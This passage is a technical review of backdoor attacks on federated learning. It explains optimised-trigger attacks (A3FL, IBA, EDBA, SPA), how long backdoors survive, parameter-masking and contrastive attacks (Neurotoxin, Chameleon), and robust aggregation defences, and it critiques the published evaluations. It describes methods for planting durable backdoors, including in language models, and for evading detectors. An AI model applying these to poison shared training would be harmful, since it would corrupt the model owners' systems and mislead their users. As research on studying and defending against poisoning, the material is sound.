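Neural Cleanse was less effective when the bars were in the corners, particularly against the split trigger. ASR fell from 85.7% to 35.4% for the full trigger, but only from 92.7% to 58.4% for the split one. After repair, the split trigger's ASR was higher with all five seeds, by 13.0 to 47.7 points. Lian and colleagues do not know why it was harder to remove. Neural Cleanse also reduced average main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points across all the repaired models.

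## Triggers optimised against the current shared model

The attackers described so far chose their triggers by hand, using a white patch, a striped wall or a pair of sunglasses. But the server sends every sampled client the full global model, so a malicious client can also compute a trigger suited to it. The client holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to reduce the error, whereas ordinary training adjusts the parameters and leaves the images unchanged.

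### The general objective

Let G be the current global model, c the attacker's target class and x ⊕ δ an image x with the trigger δ added. The client looks for the δ that minimises

average over its images x of loss(G, x ⊕ δ, c)

where the loss is small when G confidently assigns the image to class c. The client also limits δ, either to a small patch or to a faint change in every pixel. It then poisons part of its data with this trigger, using c as the false label, and trains its local model on the result. It can repeat the search whenever it receives a new global model.

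Even faint changes can have a large effect because they add up. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a linear classifier's weights for the target class are all 0.01 or −0.01, raising the values with positive weights by 0.05 and lowering the others by 0.05 adds about 1.5 to that class's score. Changing each value by 0.05 in a random direction would typically alter the score by only about 0.03.

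*Poisoning with Cerberus* (Lyu et al., 2023) presented CerP, an early attack of this kind. Each malicious client tunes the trigger and its local model together, penalising the distance between the local and global models so that its update looks ordinary.

### A3FL: a trigger that survives forgetting

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *A3FL* that triggers optimised against the current shared model could work perfectly on the malicious client's own model and still fail on the global one. With one malicious client out of 100, CerP reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% locally but a low ASR after averaging. F3BA, which also optimises its trigger, reached 100% locally at once but stayed below 20% on the global model for the first few rounds.

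The attacker cannot predict how honest clients will change the global model. A3FL therefore prepares for an unfavourable case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The malicious client keeps a second copy of the global model, G′, and

1. adjusts the trigger over several steps so that both G and G′ assign triggered images to the target class;
2. trains G′ for one step to give the triggered images their correct labels;
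3. repeats this with new batches, then poisons a quarter of its data with the finished trigger and trains its local model as usual.

The attacker chooses the trigger δ to minimise loss(G, x ⊕ δ, c) + λ · loss(G′, x ⊕ δ, c). The weight λ shrinks as G′ moves away from G, because optimising the trigger would be difficult against a copy that has unlearned it too thoroughly. If the server samples several malicious clients, one of them computes the trigger and shares it with the others.

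On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues let the malicious clients attack for 100 rounds after 1,900 clean ones. With norm clipping and a single malicious client, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75%, compared with 13.9% for the best of four other attacks. These figures may be too high, since Dao and colleagues found a clipping error in the published code and report that correcting it weakened the attack considerably.

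The forgetting step seems to matter mainly after the attack. With 20 malicious clients and plain averaging, ASR was 100% at the end of the attack with or without the step. After 1,000 clean rounds, ASR was 84.7% with it and 69.0% without it. Under norm clipping, setting the weight of G′ to zero changed ASR by at most half a percentage point during the attack. A3FL's early lead over CerP must therefore have another cause, perhaps that CerP restricts its local model more tightly.

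### IBA: a generator of faint changes

A3FL puts the same patch on every image. *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce a different perturbation for each image. No pixel may change by more than ε, which spreads the trigger over the whole image and helps it evade Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for small patches. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses a generator to create flexible triggers.

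In the first phase of IBA, the malicious client trains only the generator and sends the server honest updates. The second phase begins once the generator fools the client's local model on at least 85% of images. The client then trains the local model on triggered images as well as ordinary ones, giving both equal weight. It keeps retraining the generator from time to time as the global model changes.

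The limit ε starts at 0.3, which makes the search easier, and then falls by 0.1% per round towards 0.05. It takes about 1,790 rounds to reach 0.05, and is still about 0.18 after 500 rounds, the length of the main experiments. The triggers in those experiments may therefore have been much more visible than a limit of 0.05 would allow. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues write that changes to MNIST digits are usually invisible when ε is below 0.01.

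In Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, one malicious client took part in every tenth round, so one update in 100 was malicious. The attack success rate reached 87.1%, while main-task accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.5%. Training the generator takes extra time, and Chen and colleagues point out that extra computation delays an attacker's upload. But Nguyen and colleagues note that the client can also train the generator in rounds when it does not take part.

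### BackFed's results

In BackFed's 300-round test on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, A3FL reached an attack success rate of 96.9% and IBA 100%, compared with 58.2% for a fixed patch. Both optimised triggers had a lifespan of 299 rounds, but their true lifespans may be longer because the test covered only 300 clean rounds.

On FEMNIST, A3FL reached 60.1%, less than the fixed patch's 65.2%, and lasted 40 rounds. Dao and colleagues conclude that optimised triggers work less well on small greyscale images because there is less to optimise. This explanation fits A3FL, whose patch has 75 adjustable values on CIFAR-10 (5 × 5 pixels in three colours) but only 16 on FEMNIST. However, IBA, which can alter the whole image, reached 97.6% on FEMNIST.

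The next table gives ASR at the end of the attack for several aggregation rules. RLR (robust learning rate) reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Server's rule | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, FEMNIST | IBA, CIFAR-10 | IBA, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.9% | 60.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Norm clipping | 90.0% | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Median | 98.9% | 53.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
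| Trimmed mean | 100.0% | 86.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| RFA | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Krum | 31.9% | 3.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 64.5% | 0.2% | 60.8% | 73.9% |

Krum substantially weakened A3FL but had no effect on IBA. RLR was the only rule that clearly reduced IBA's ASR on both datasets, but it is hardly usable on FEMNIST, where it lowered main-task accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9% even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, both attacks reached 100% ASR in at least one round under RLR.

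Dao and colleagues also tested detectors, which try to discard malicious updates before averaging. The table shows the share of malicious updates each detector caught on CIFAR-10 and the resulting ASR.

| Detector | A3FL updates caught | A3FL's ASR | IBA updates caught | IBA's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 2.7% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 10.3% | 99.6% | 11.1% | 100.0% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 93.5% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
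| RFLBAT | 36.3% | 93.8% | 35.2% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 60.5% | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 93.5% | 17.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

According to the text accompanying the table, optimised triggers defeat all the detectors and return ASR to between 60% and 100%. The table contradicts this for BackdoorIndicator, which tests submitted models on an extra task built from unrelated data and held A3FL to 17.2%. Multi-Krum also caught most malicious updates, although it was given the number of malicious clients in each round.

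BackdoorIndicator succeeded but had many false positives. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the sampled clients were malicious on average, so if a server rejected every update, about 15% of its rejections would be correct. Against A3FL, 12.9% of BackdoorIndicator's rejections were correct, which means that it rejected nearly all the honest updates as well. On FEMNIST, it flagged 99.1% of updates in rounds without an attacker, and main-task accuracy was 61.3%.

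### Planted or already there?

Dao and colleagues found that an optimised trigger could have an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. At that point the trigger is only a universal adversarial perturbation, a change that misleads a model on many different inputs. The general objective above is the usual way to compute one. ASR therefore includes both the weakness the model already had and the one the attacker planted.

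The same problem affects measurements of lifespan. Honest training can overwrite a planted backdoor, but it does little to remove a model's existing weakness to adversarial examples. If the global model changes slowly, a perturbation may keep working for hundreds of rounds without any backdoor. IBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell only from 87.5% to 83.2% in 250 clean rounds. This could reflect a durable backdoor, a durable perturbation or both.

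In IBA, the generator must fool an unpoisoned local model on 85% of images before the client sends its first poisoned update. But Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of only 9.5% without an attack, and 0.56% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both figures are close to chance, so these baselines probably do not measure a trained generator's effect on a clean model.

An experiment could separate the effect of poisoning from that of trigger optimisation by training two global models from the same initial parameters, with the same clients sampled in each round. Malicious clients would optimise triggers in both runs, but in one run they would send only honest updates. The researcher would then test each trigger on both models. If the trigger from the poisoned run had an attack success rate of 97% on the poisoned model and 60% on the clean one, poisoning would account for 37 percentage points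 of that trigger's success.

An attacker could have used the trigger from the clean run without poisoning the model. If that trigger also reached 97% on the clean model, poisoning would have gained the attacker nothing at that stage. Poisoning might still help later, if the attacker lost access to the model and could no longer compute new triggers. To measure how long the triggers keep working, the researcher would freeze both and continue training both models with honest clients only.

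BackFed's detector results provide a rough substitute for this experiment. The server sampled about 300 malicious clients during the attack. If BackdoorIndicator's detection rates applied throughout, only about two of IBA's malicious updates and about 20 of A3FL's reached the global model. IBA's ASR was still 100%, while A3FL's was 17.2%. In BackFed, IBA's success on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have come almost entirely from the perturbation, while A3FL depended much more on planting the backdoor. The 60% measured before poisoning is consistent with this, because IBA's generator can improve further during the attack.

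In the original IBA experiments, Krum reduced IBA's ASR to 27.1% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on MNIST, which would be surprising if the perturbation alone were enough for the attack to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low ASR to Krum replacing the global model with a single client's model in each round, so that the generator cannot keep up. These replacements would also make an ordinary perturbation less reliable, so the result does not settle whether the perturbation alone is enough.

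Rejecting all malicious updates can prevent an attacker from planting a backdoor, but the model would still have its original weakness to adversarial examples. The attacker must also be able to alter the input digitally, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge for IBA. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object to pixel triggers because an attacker with that ability could use an adversarial example anyway. Their objection is especially strong here because the attacker has already computed one.

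### EDBA: separating the backdoor from the main task

In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of A3FL and IBA, arguing that a trigger resembling an adversarial perturbation may push inputs across an existing class boundary without creating an independent backdoor that survives training by honest clients.

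The EDBA attack searches for a trigger that makes the model's output on a triggered image as different as possible from its output on the clean one, even if the model misclassifies the clean image. It measures this difference by the cosine similarity between the two lists of class scores, which is 1 when they are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The malicious client adjusts the trigger to lower this similarity, and adopts the new trigger if it differs enough from the old one. The client uses the target label only after this search, when it trains on a mixture in which a tenth of the examples are poisoned, with a penalty for distance from the global model.

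A client cannot adjust words in small steps as it can pixels, so for text EDBA uses rare words chosen by hand and optimises their positions. It replaces one word of a sentence at a time with a placeholder, measures how much the model's output changes, and puts the trigger words where the change is largest.

Leaving out the target class should make the first trigger less likely to produce the attacker's label on a clean model, so a high ASR would be somewhat better evidence that the attack planted a backdoor. But a trigger that moves the output as far as possible from the clean prediction is still an adversarial perturbation, and it may favour one class by chance. In later rounds, the client also optimises against a model that may already contain the backdoor. Testing EDBA's triggers on a clean twin would show how far it achieves the separation it aims for.

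## How long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves

A phone may take part in training only once, while the server goes on training for months before it releases the model. A backdoor from that phone has to survive many rounds of updates from honest devices. Attack studies therefore measure how long backdoors last, and several attacks are designed mainly to make them last longer.

### Measuring lifespan

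A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds that its attack success rate stays above a threshold κ after the server last aggregates a malicious update. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) proposed this measure in *Neurotoxin* and usually set κ to 50%. They used a higher threshold for tasks with two classes, where guessing already gives 50%.

The definition is ambiguous if ASR recovers after a drop. For example, if ASR in the first five clean rounds is 80%, 60%, 45%, 55% and 40%, it first falls below 50% in round 3 but is above 50% again in round 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the first drop in words, but their formula gives the last round above the threshold. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) also uses the last round. The choice can matter, because ASR dipped and recovered in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 experiments when the attacker used a low learning rate.

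A high attack success rate (ASR) during an attack does little to predict how long the backdoor will last. Lian and colleagues call success during continued poisoning "exposure" and use "persistence" only for success that remains after the last malicious update. They reviewed 19 studies of coordinated attacks, 12 of which reported no results for the period after the attack ended. None of the other seven compared its attack with Neurotoxin, Chameleon or IBA under the same attack schedule.

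A backdoor does not need to last long if the attacker keeps returning. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, model a simpler kind of training, in which the model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step. In their model, a backdoor disappears after a certain number of honest steps in a row, and one malicious step before then restores it to full strength. Suppose removal takes 51 honest steps in a row. The expected wait for such a run is about 67 steps if one step in 100 is malicious, and about 2,150 steps if one in ten is.

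Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and would hardly need the backdoor to last.

A backdoor can recover quickly if the attacker returns. In a peer-to-peer experiment in *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), the attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points in the 80 rounds after the attacker stopped, and rose again rapidly when the attacker resumed.

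### How honest training erases a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues explain why backdoors fade with a model in which the backdoor depends on a single weight. The attacker raises this weight and leaves. If honest clients also use the weight for the main task, their training may push it back down in any later round, so the chance that the backdoor survives shrinks as training continues. If they hardly use the weight, it may stay where the attacker put it.

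Dai and Li looked instead for the training images that cause the forgetting. They used model replacement to plant a CIFAR-10 backdoor that labels cars in front of striped walls as birds. Then they removed certain kinds of images from the honest clients' data and continued training. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other cars and faded sooner when they removed the birds. Removing anything else made very little difference.

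An attacker might train the network to label cars in front of striped walls as "bird". These cars look much like any others, so the network represents them in similar ways. When an honest client trains on ordinary cars labeled "car", the poisoned images tend to get that label back as well. Bird images tend to preserve the backdoor, because they keep training the network to output "bird". Dai and Li call the ordinary car images interferers and the bird images facilitators.

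The attacker's mix of training data also affects how long the backdoor lasts. When Dai and Li trained the malicious model on poisoned images alone, it overfitted and the backdoor faded quickly. Adding ordinary images, including cars, made the backdoor last longer, probably because the model then had to learn what distinguishes the poisoned cars from the rest.

### Why some backdoors fade slowly

A backdoor in a language model lasts longer if it relies on rare words. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, called its embedding, which honest training changes mainly when the word occurs in the clients' text. If the attacker alters the embedding of a rare place name, few honest clients will change it back, whereas the embedding of a common word such as "people" changes in almost every round.

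Zhang and colleagues measured how long backdoors last using ordinary poisoning on Reddit posts. After 80 rounds of attack, a backdoor on sentences about roads in particular places lasted 124 rounds, while one on sentences about people in particular countries lasted 44. Shortening another backdoor's trigger from a three-word phrase to one common word reduced its lifespan from 78 rounds to 32. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found in 2018 that rare trigger words require smaller updates, so a backdoor with a rare trigger is easier to plant as well as harder to erase.

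The attacker's learning rate also matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw an early drop in ASR at a low rate, but the drop did not occur at a higher one.

Backdoors also last longer when each honest client has fewer images that contradict them. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker relabeled images of one class as another. With ordinary poisoning, the backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images spread over ten times as many classes.

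The effect of the network's size is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, kept its backdoors much better than a small recurrent network. But they attacked GPT-2 from the first round and the small network from round 2,000, so size was not the only difference. Dai and Li found the opposite with images. When they replaced an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one, the number of rounds in which ordinary poisoning kept ASR above 40% fell from 215 to 13.

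### Neurotoxin

Neurotoxin tries to place the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. It relies on the observation that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the length of an honest update. The malicious client

1. takes the change in the global model during the previous round as an estimate of the next honest update;
2. marks the k% of coordinates in which this change was largest, ignoring its sign;
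3. trains on poisoned data, but sets the marked coordinates of the gradient to zero before each step.

The third step is a projection, because it removes the part of the gradient that lies in the marked directions. Suppose that a model has five parameters and that the global model last changed by

(0.90, −0.05, 0.02, −0.70, 0.10)

With k = 40, the client marks the first and fourth coordinates, which account for 99% of the squared length of this change. If the poisoned data call for a step of

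(−0.50, 0.30, −0.20, 0.40, 0.10)

the client takes the step

(0, 0.30, −0.20, 0, 0.10)

If the next honest update resembles the last one, it will change each of the three parameters that carry the backdoor by at most 0.10. But the malicious step is now half as long, so the client may need more rounds to plant the backdoor.

In practice, k has to be much smaller than 40. The table shows backdoor lifespans, in rounds, on Reddit after 80-round attacks against a server that used norm clipping. The first row shows ordinary poisoning.

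| Coordinates masked | People in certain countries | People of certain skin colours | Roads in certain places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Masking 1% or 5% of the parameters made the backdoor last longer than it did with ordinary poisoning in every case. Masking 15% was enough to make two of the three backdoors fade sooner, because too few useful parameters remained.

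Neurotoxin gave the largest relative gains with triggers that honest training normally erases quickly. With a single common word as the trigger, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 32 rounds to 122. When the server sampled 100 clients per round instead of ten, Neurotoxin extended the lifespan from 56 rounds to 154, although only one update in 2,000 was malicious over the whole of training. It made little difference on GPT-2 and on IMDB film reviews, where backdoors were easy to plant without it.

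Zhang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the backdoor was to parameter changes, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error on backdoor examples. A high value means the error rises steeply when the parameters move in some direction. On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning had a value of 899 and a lifespan of 116 rounds, while Neurotoxin had a value of 210 and a lifespan of 405 rounds. Elsewhere the paper gives Neurotoxin's lifespan on CIFAR-10 as 279 rounds, so the size of the gain in lifespan is uncertain.

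### Chameleon

Chameleon, an attack by Dai and Li, uses two stages of local training to change how the network represents poisoned images, rather than choosing particular parameters. This lets clean images of the target class help maintain the backdoor.

In the first stage, the malicious client trains every part of the network except the final classifier. This part, the encoder, turns each image i into a list of numbers z_i, scaled to length 1. For an image i and another image s with the same label, the client reduces

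−log [ exp(z_i · z_s / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other images a, and τ (tau) controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. This is a contrastive loss. It becomes smaller when images with the same label have similar representations and images with different labels do not. The striped-wall cars carry the label "bird", so training moves them towards the real birds and away from the other cars. In the second stage, the client freezes the encoder and trains the classifier as usual.

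Dai and Li also use a factor β to give extra weight to images with the target label. In their printed formula, β is inside the logarithm, where it only adds a constant and cannot affect training. But changing β did affect their results, so their code presumably multiplies the whole term by β.

They compared Chameleon with ordinary poisoning, Neurotoxin and Anticipate, an attack that takes future honest updates into account during local training. One malicious client took part in every round of the attack, which lasted 230 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 150 on CIFAR-100. The table gives lifespans in rounds.

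| Dataset | Backdoor | Chameleon | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cars in front of striped walls | 1,106 | 283 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cars with racing stripes | 264 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bicycles on a black background | 661 | 229 |

The racing-stripe backdoor may have been less durable than the striped-wall one because racing stripes vary more in colour and position. Pixel-trigger backdoors also faded sooner when the trigger's position varied from image to image than when it was fixed.

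Chameleon's lead depends on how the data are distributed. In the bicycle test, the clients' data followed a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.9. With α = 0.5, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 261 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 230. The malicious client also needs images of both the original and the target class. If the data are very uneven, it may have too few, in which case Dai and Li assume the attacker can collect more elsewhere.

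The server's defences shortened the backdoor's lifespan. In the bicycle test, adding weak noise to norm clipping reduced it from 661 rounds to 150, and adding Krum reduced it to 72.

### SPA

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of similar representations further. The malicious client trains the network to represent triggered images like real images of the target class, so the classifier gives them the target label without being trained to do so. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of clean images close to those of the current global model. The client also optimises the trigger against the global model, as A3FL does.

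In the durability test, three of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server sampled clients at random. The attack ran from round 2,000 to round 2,100, and its success rate then stayed above 90% until the experiment ended at round 3,000. A3FL's backdoor lasted about as long, while backdoors with fixed triggers faded quickly.

As with A3FL and IBA, this result does not show that the planted backdoor itself lasted. Zhu and colleagues describe the optimised trigger as exploiting a weakness that the global model already has. With a trigger that was not optimised, ASR was 68% at the end of a single-client attack, compared with 99.9% for the full method. Every version that Zhu and colleagues tested included malicious training of the network, so they did not measure how well the optimised trigger works on a clean model.

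### Tests by other researchers

Neurotoxin has done less well in other researchers' experiments. In Dai and Li's bicycle test, its backdoor lasted 112 rounds, compared with 133 for ordinary poisoning. Zhu and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon on CIFAR-10 with one randomly sampled attacker, who took part about ten times. ASR at the end of the attack was 63.8% for Neurotoxin and 48.8% for Chameleon, but 67.0% for ordinary poisoning. The ASR figures do not measure lifespan, but they suggest that an attacker with few chances to take part may do better without either method.

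The original experiments also tested Neurotoxin under favourable conditions. According to Dao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so the measured lifespans may partly reflect memorised examples. The image attack by Zhang and colleagues also relabelled a single class, whereas most other studies use a trigger meant to work on images of every class.

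Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, once with one dataset shared by all malicious clients and once with a different dataset for each. They found that both methods depended on the shared dataset. They argue that clients with different data choose different masks in Neurotoxin and train different encoders in Chameleon. Their combined updates then affect more of the parameters that honest clients use, and honest training erases the backdoor sooner.

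This explanation applies to Neurotoxin only if each client computes its mask from its own data. In the published algorithm, the mask comes from the last change in the global model, which is the same for every client in a round. Separate datasets could still weaken the attack simply because the malicious gradients would differ.

It is also unclear which of the two conditions is more realistic. Ten phones infected with malware would hold ten different sets of data, but the attacker controls all ten and could send them the same set of poisoned examples. Dao and colleagues allow malicious clients to share triggers and updates, so sharing data would not require a much stronger attacker.

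In November 2026, Lian and colleagues added a single Neurotoxin attacker to their experiments, and it did not match a single attacker who used ordinary poisoning. They caution that their version may perform worse than the tuned original, and mention that it estimates the direction of honest updates from the previous global update instead of from clean data. But the *Neurotoxin* paper describes the method the same way.

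Too few attack rounds may be a better explanation. In both of Lian and colleagues' main schedules, a single malicious client sends only about 20 updates. The shortest attack in the original experiments had 40, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Neurotoxin plants backdoors more slowly and gains less from short attacks.

### The server's learning rate

A high server learning rate makes each round's step larger, which helps the attacker plant a backdoor and then helps honest clients erase it.

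Suppose an attack has raised one parameter from 1.00 to 1.20, and every honest client's training would return it to 1.00. With a server learning rate of 1, the server adopts the average of the local models and removes the change in one round. With a rate of 0.5, half of the change remains after one round. With a rate of 0.1, removing half of it takes about seven rounds. A lower rate slows the attacker's progress towards 1.20 in the same way.

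Using a fixed patch, Dao and colleagues found that at higher rates, ASR rose faster and reached higher values during the attack but also fell faster afterwards. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. This range is a rough guide at best, since it comes from tests with one kind of trigger. The better choice also depends on whether the attacker is likely to return.

The same effect makes lifespans from different papers hard to compare. In BackFed, the fixed-patch backdoor lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 with a server rate of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used a plain average, which corresponds to a rate of 1, and their backdoor from 40 rounds of ordinary poisoning lasted only 11 to 18 rounds on Reddit. The tasks differ too, but some of the gap probably comes from the server rate.

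Limiting clients' training can also make the global model forget a backdoor more slowly. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, penalises local models for moving far from the global model. In Dai and Li's bicycle test, it increased the backdoor's lifespan from 661 rounds to 1,522 for Chameleon and from 112 to 472 for Neurotoxin. The gains were smaller with more uneven data, and in one case Neurotoxin's lifespan fell.

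### Sparse attacks and what remains

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a backdoor disappears completely or settles at a low level. Its attack builds on Neurotoxin and on SDBA, a 2025 attack that combines Neurotoxin's mask with a choice of layers to make backdoors more durable and harder to detect.

Four agencies jointly trained a model to recognise crimes and accidents in surveillance videos, and all four took part in every round. One agency, which had the most data, was malicious and relabelled its low-light videos of such incidents as normal. It then sent only the 5% to 25% of its update's coordinates that usually change least, multiplied by 1.5. This mask is much stricter than Neurotoxin's, which leaves out only a few per cent of the coordinates.

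The attack began in round 50 of 1,000. The malicious agency poisoned every round of the attack phase in the continuous version and attacked intermittently in the sparse version. The table gives averages over five mask sizes. ASR here is the share of low-light incidents that the model labels as normal.

| Attack and server's rule | Highest ASR | Loss of main-task accuracy (points) | Clean rounds with ASR of 25% or more | Rounds until ASR settles below 25% |
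|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, FedAvg | 56.7% | 1.7 | 336 | 120 |
| Continuous, FedAvg | 77.1% | 7.5 | 301 | 82 |
| Sparse, FedProx | 54.2% | 1.0 | 308 | 119 |
| Continuous, FedProx | 72.6% | 4.2 | 316 | 136 |

The sparse attack did less damage to main-task accuracy, which would make it harder to notice. Kaur and colleagues also conclude that sparse attacks last longer, but the evidence is weak. The difference is modest under FedAvg and reverses under FedProx. In the Neurotoxin experiments, attacking every second round instead of every round shortened the backdoor's lifespan, from 17 rounds to 11 for ordinary poisoning and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin.

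None of these backdoors lasted long by the usual threshold, an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. Under FedAvg, ASR fell to 50% two or three rounds after the sparse attacks ended and five to ten rounds after the continuous ones ended.

The 336 rounds are all the clean rounds in which ASR was at least 25%, whether or not they were consecutive. Many of them came after ASR had supposedly settled below that level. The two figures are compatible only if the settling time refers to a smoothed curve, around which single rounds fluctuate. The standard deviation after the attack was about six percentage points, so if ASR varied at random around a constant level, 336 of some 920 rounds above 25% would imply an average of about 23%.

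Kaur and colleagues interpret the remaining errors as a backdoor that honest training cannot remove. But they do not compare these errors with the model's errors on low-light incidents before the attack, which they show only in round-by-round plots. Low-light videos are hard to classify, and a clean model that missed 23% of these incidents would produce much the same results.

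## Aggregation rules meant to resist outliers

Norm clipping treats each update separately. A server can also use robust aggregation, which compares the updates in a round and combines them by a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Most of these rules come from research on Byzantine clients, which may send anything and may collude. That research mainly aimed to stop such clients from ruining the model's accuracy, not to stop backdoors.

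In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no weighted sum of the updates is safe from even one malicious client. A client that knows the other updates can make the sum equal any vector U by subtracting the others' weighted updates from U, dividing the result by its own weight, and submitting that as its update. The model-replacement formula that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used for backdoors a year later is the same, except that it leaves out the honest updates.

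### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the values that the clients send for a parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the n values from x₁ to xₙ, drops the k smallest and the k largest, and averages the rest:

(xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

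The number k must be at least the number of malicious clients and less than n/2, so the server must know an upper bound on the number of attackers, while the median only requires an honest majority. Yin and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use the geometric median, which treats each client's model as a whole. Their rule, RFA, looks for the point z that minimises

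Σ αᵢ ‖z − wᵢ‖

where wᵢ is client i's local model and αᵢ its weight. Each model pulls z towards itself with a force that depends only on its weight, so a model 1,000 units away pulls no harder than one 10 units away. The server starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces z with a weighted average of the models, in which client i has the weight

βᵢ = αᵢ / max(ν, ‖z − wᵢ‖)

The small constant ν prevents division by zero. Three repetitions were enough in the experiments. Because each step is an ordinary average, RFA can run under secure aggregation.

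RFA tolerates corrupted models as long as they hold less than half of the total weight. Pillutla and colleagues weight each client by the size of its dataset, so an attacker could exceed that limit with few clients by exaggerating how much data they hold. Their convergence proof assumes that the data is identically distributed, that the problem is least squares, and that even corrupted clients carry out the aggregation steps honestly. They tested RFA with inverted images, reversed text and updates designed to wreck the average, but not with backdoors.

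### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update and discards the rest. The server decides on the largest number f of malicious clients it wants to tolerate, then gives each update Δᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update.

Krum ignores distant updates because two colluding attackers could otherwise get a malicious update selected. One could send a huge update that shifts the average of all updates far away, and the other could send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. Krum's robustness proof requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n the number of clients, so with ten clients it covers at most three attackers. The proof also assumes that honest updates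 are independent and identically distributed.

Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it uses more of the clients' data than Krum does. Researchers are still studying its theory, for example in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

### One example under four rules

Suppose four honest clients send updates of 0.90, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.20 for a parameter, and a fifth client is malicious. The table shows the result when the attacker sends 10 and when it sends 1.10.

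| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.83 | 1.05 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1.00 | 1.05 |

In the first case, only the mean falls outside the range of the honest values. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update 1.00 has the lowest score, 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, while the attacker's score is about 157.5. The trimmed mean drops the attacker's 10, but also the honest 0.90.

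In the second case, nothing distinguishes the attacker from an honest client, and its update is closer to the centre than two of the honest ones. Without the attacker, the mean would be 1.0375 and the median 1.025, so the attacker moves the mean by 0.0125 and the median by 0.025. A rule that favours central values can thus give an attacker who stays near the centre more influence than the mean would.

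### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, wanted a rule that works against any number of colluders. They assume that clients controlled by one attacker pursue the same goal and therefore send more similar updates than honest clients do. Their rule, FoolsGold, has four steps:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far.
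2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these sums, which depends on their directions and not their lengths.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, with a correction that protects honest clients who happen to resemble an attacker.
4. It subtracts this similarity from 1 to get α, rescales α so that the largest value is 1, and gives the client the weight ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

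If the rescaling changes nothing, a client with a highest similarity of 0.2 keeps its full weight, one with 0.5 keeps half, and one with 0.9 gets none.

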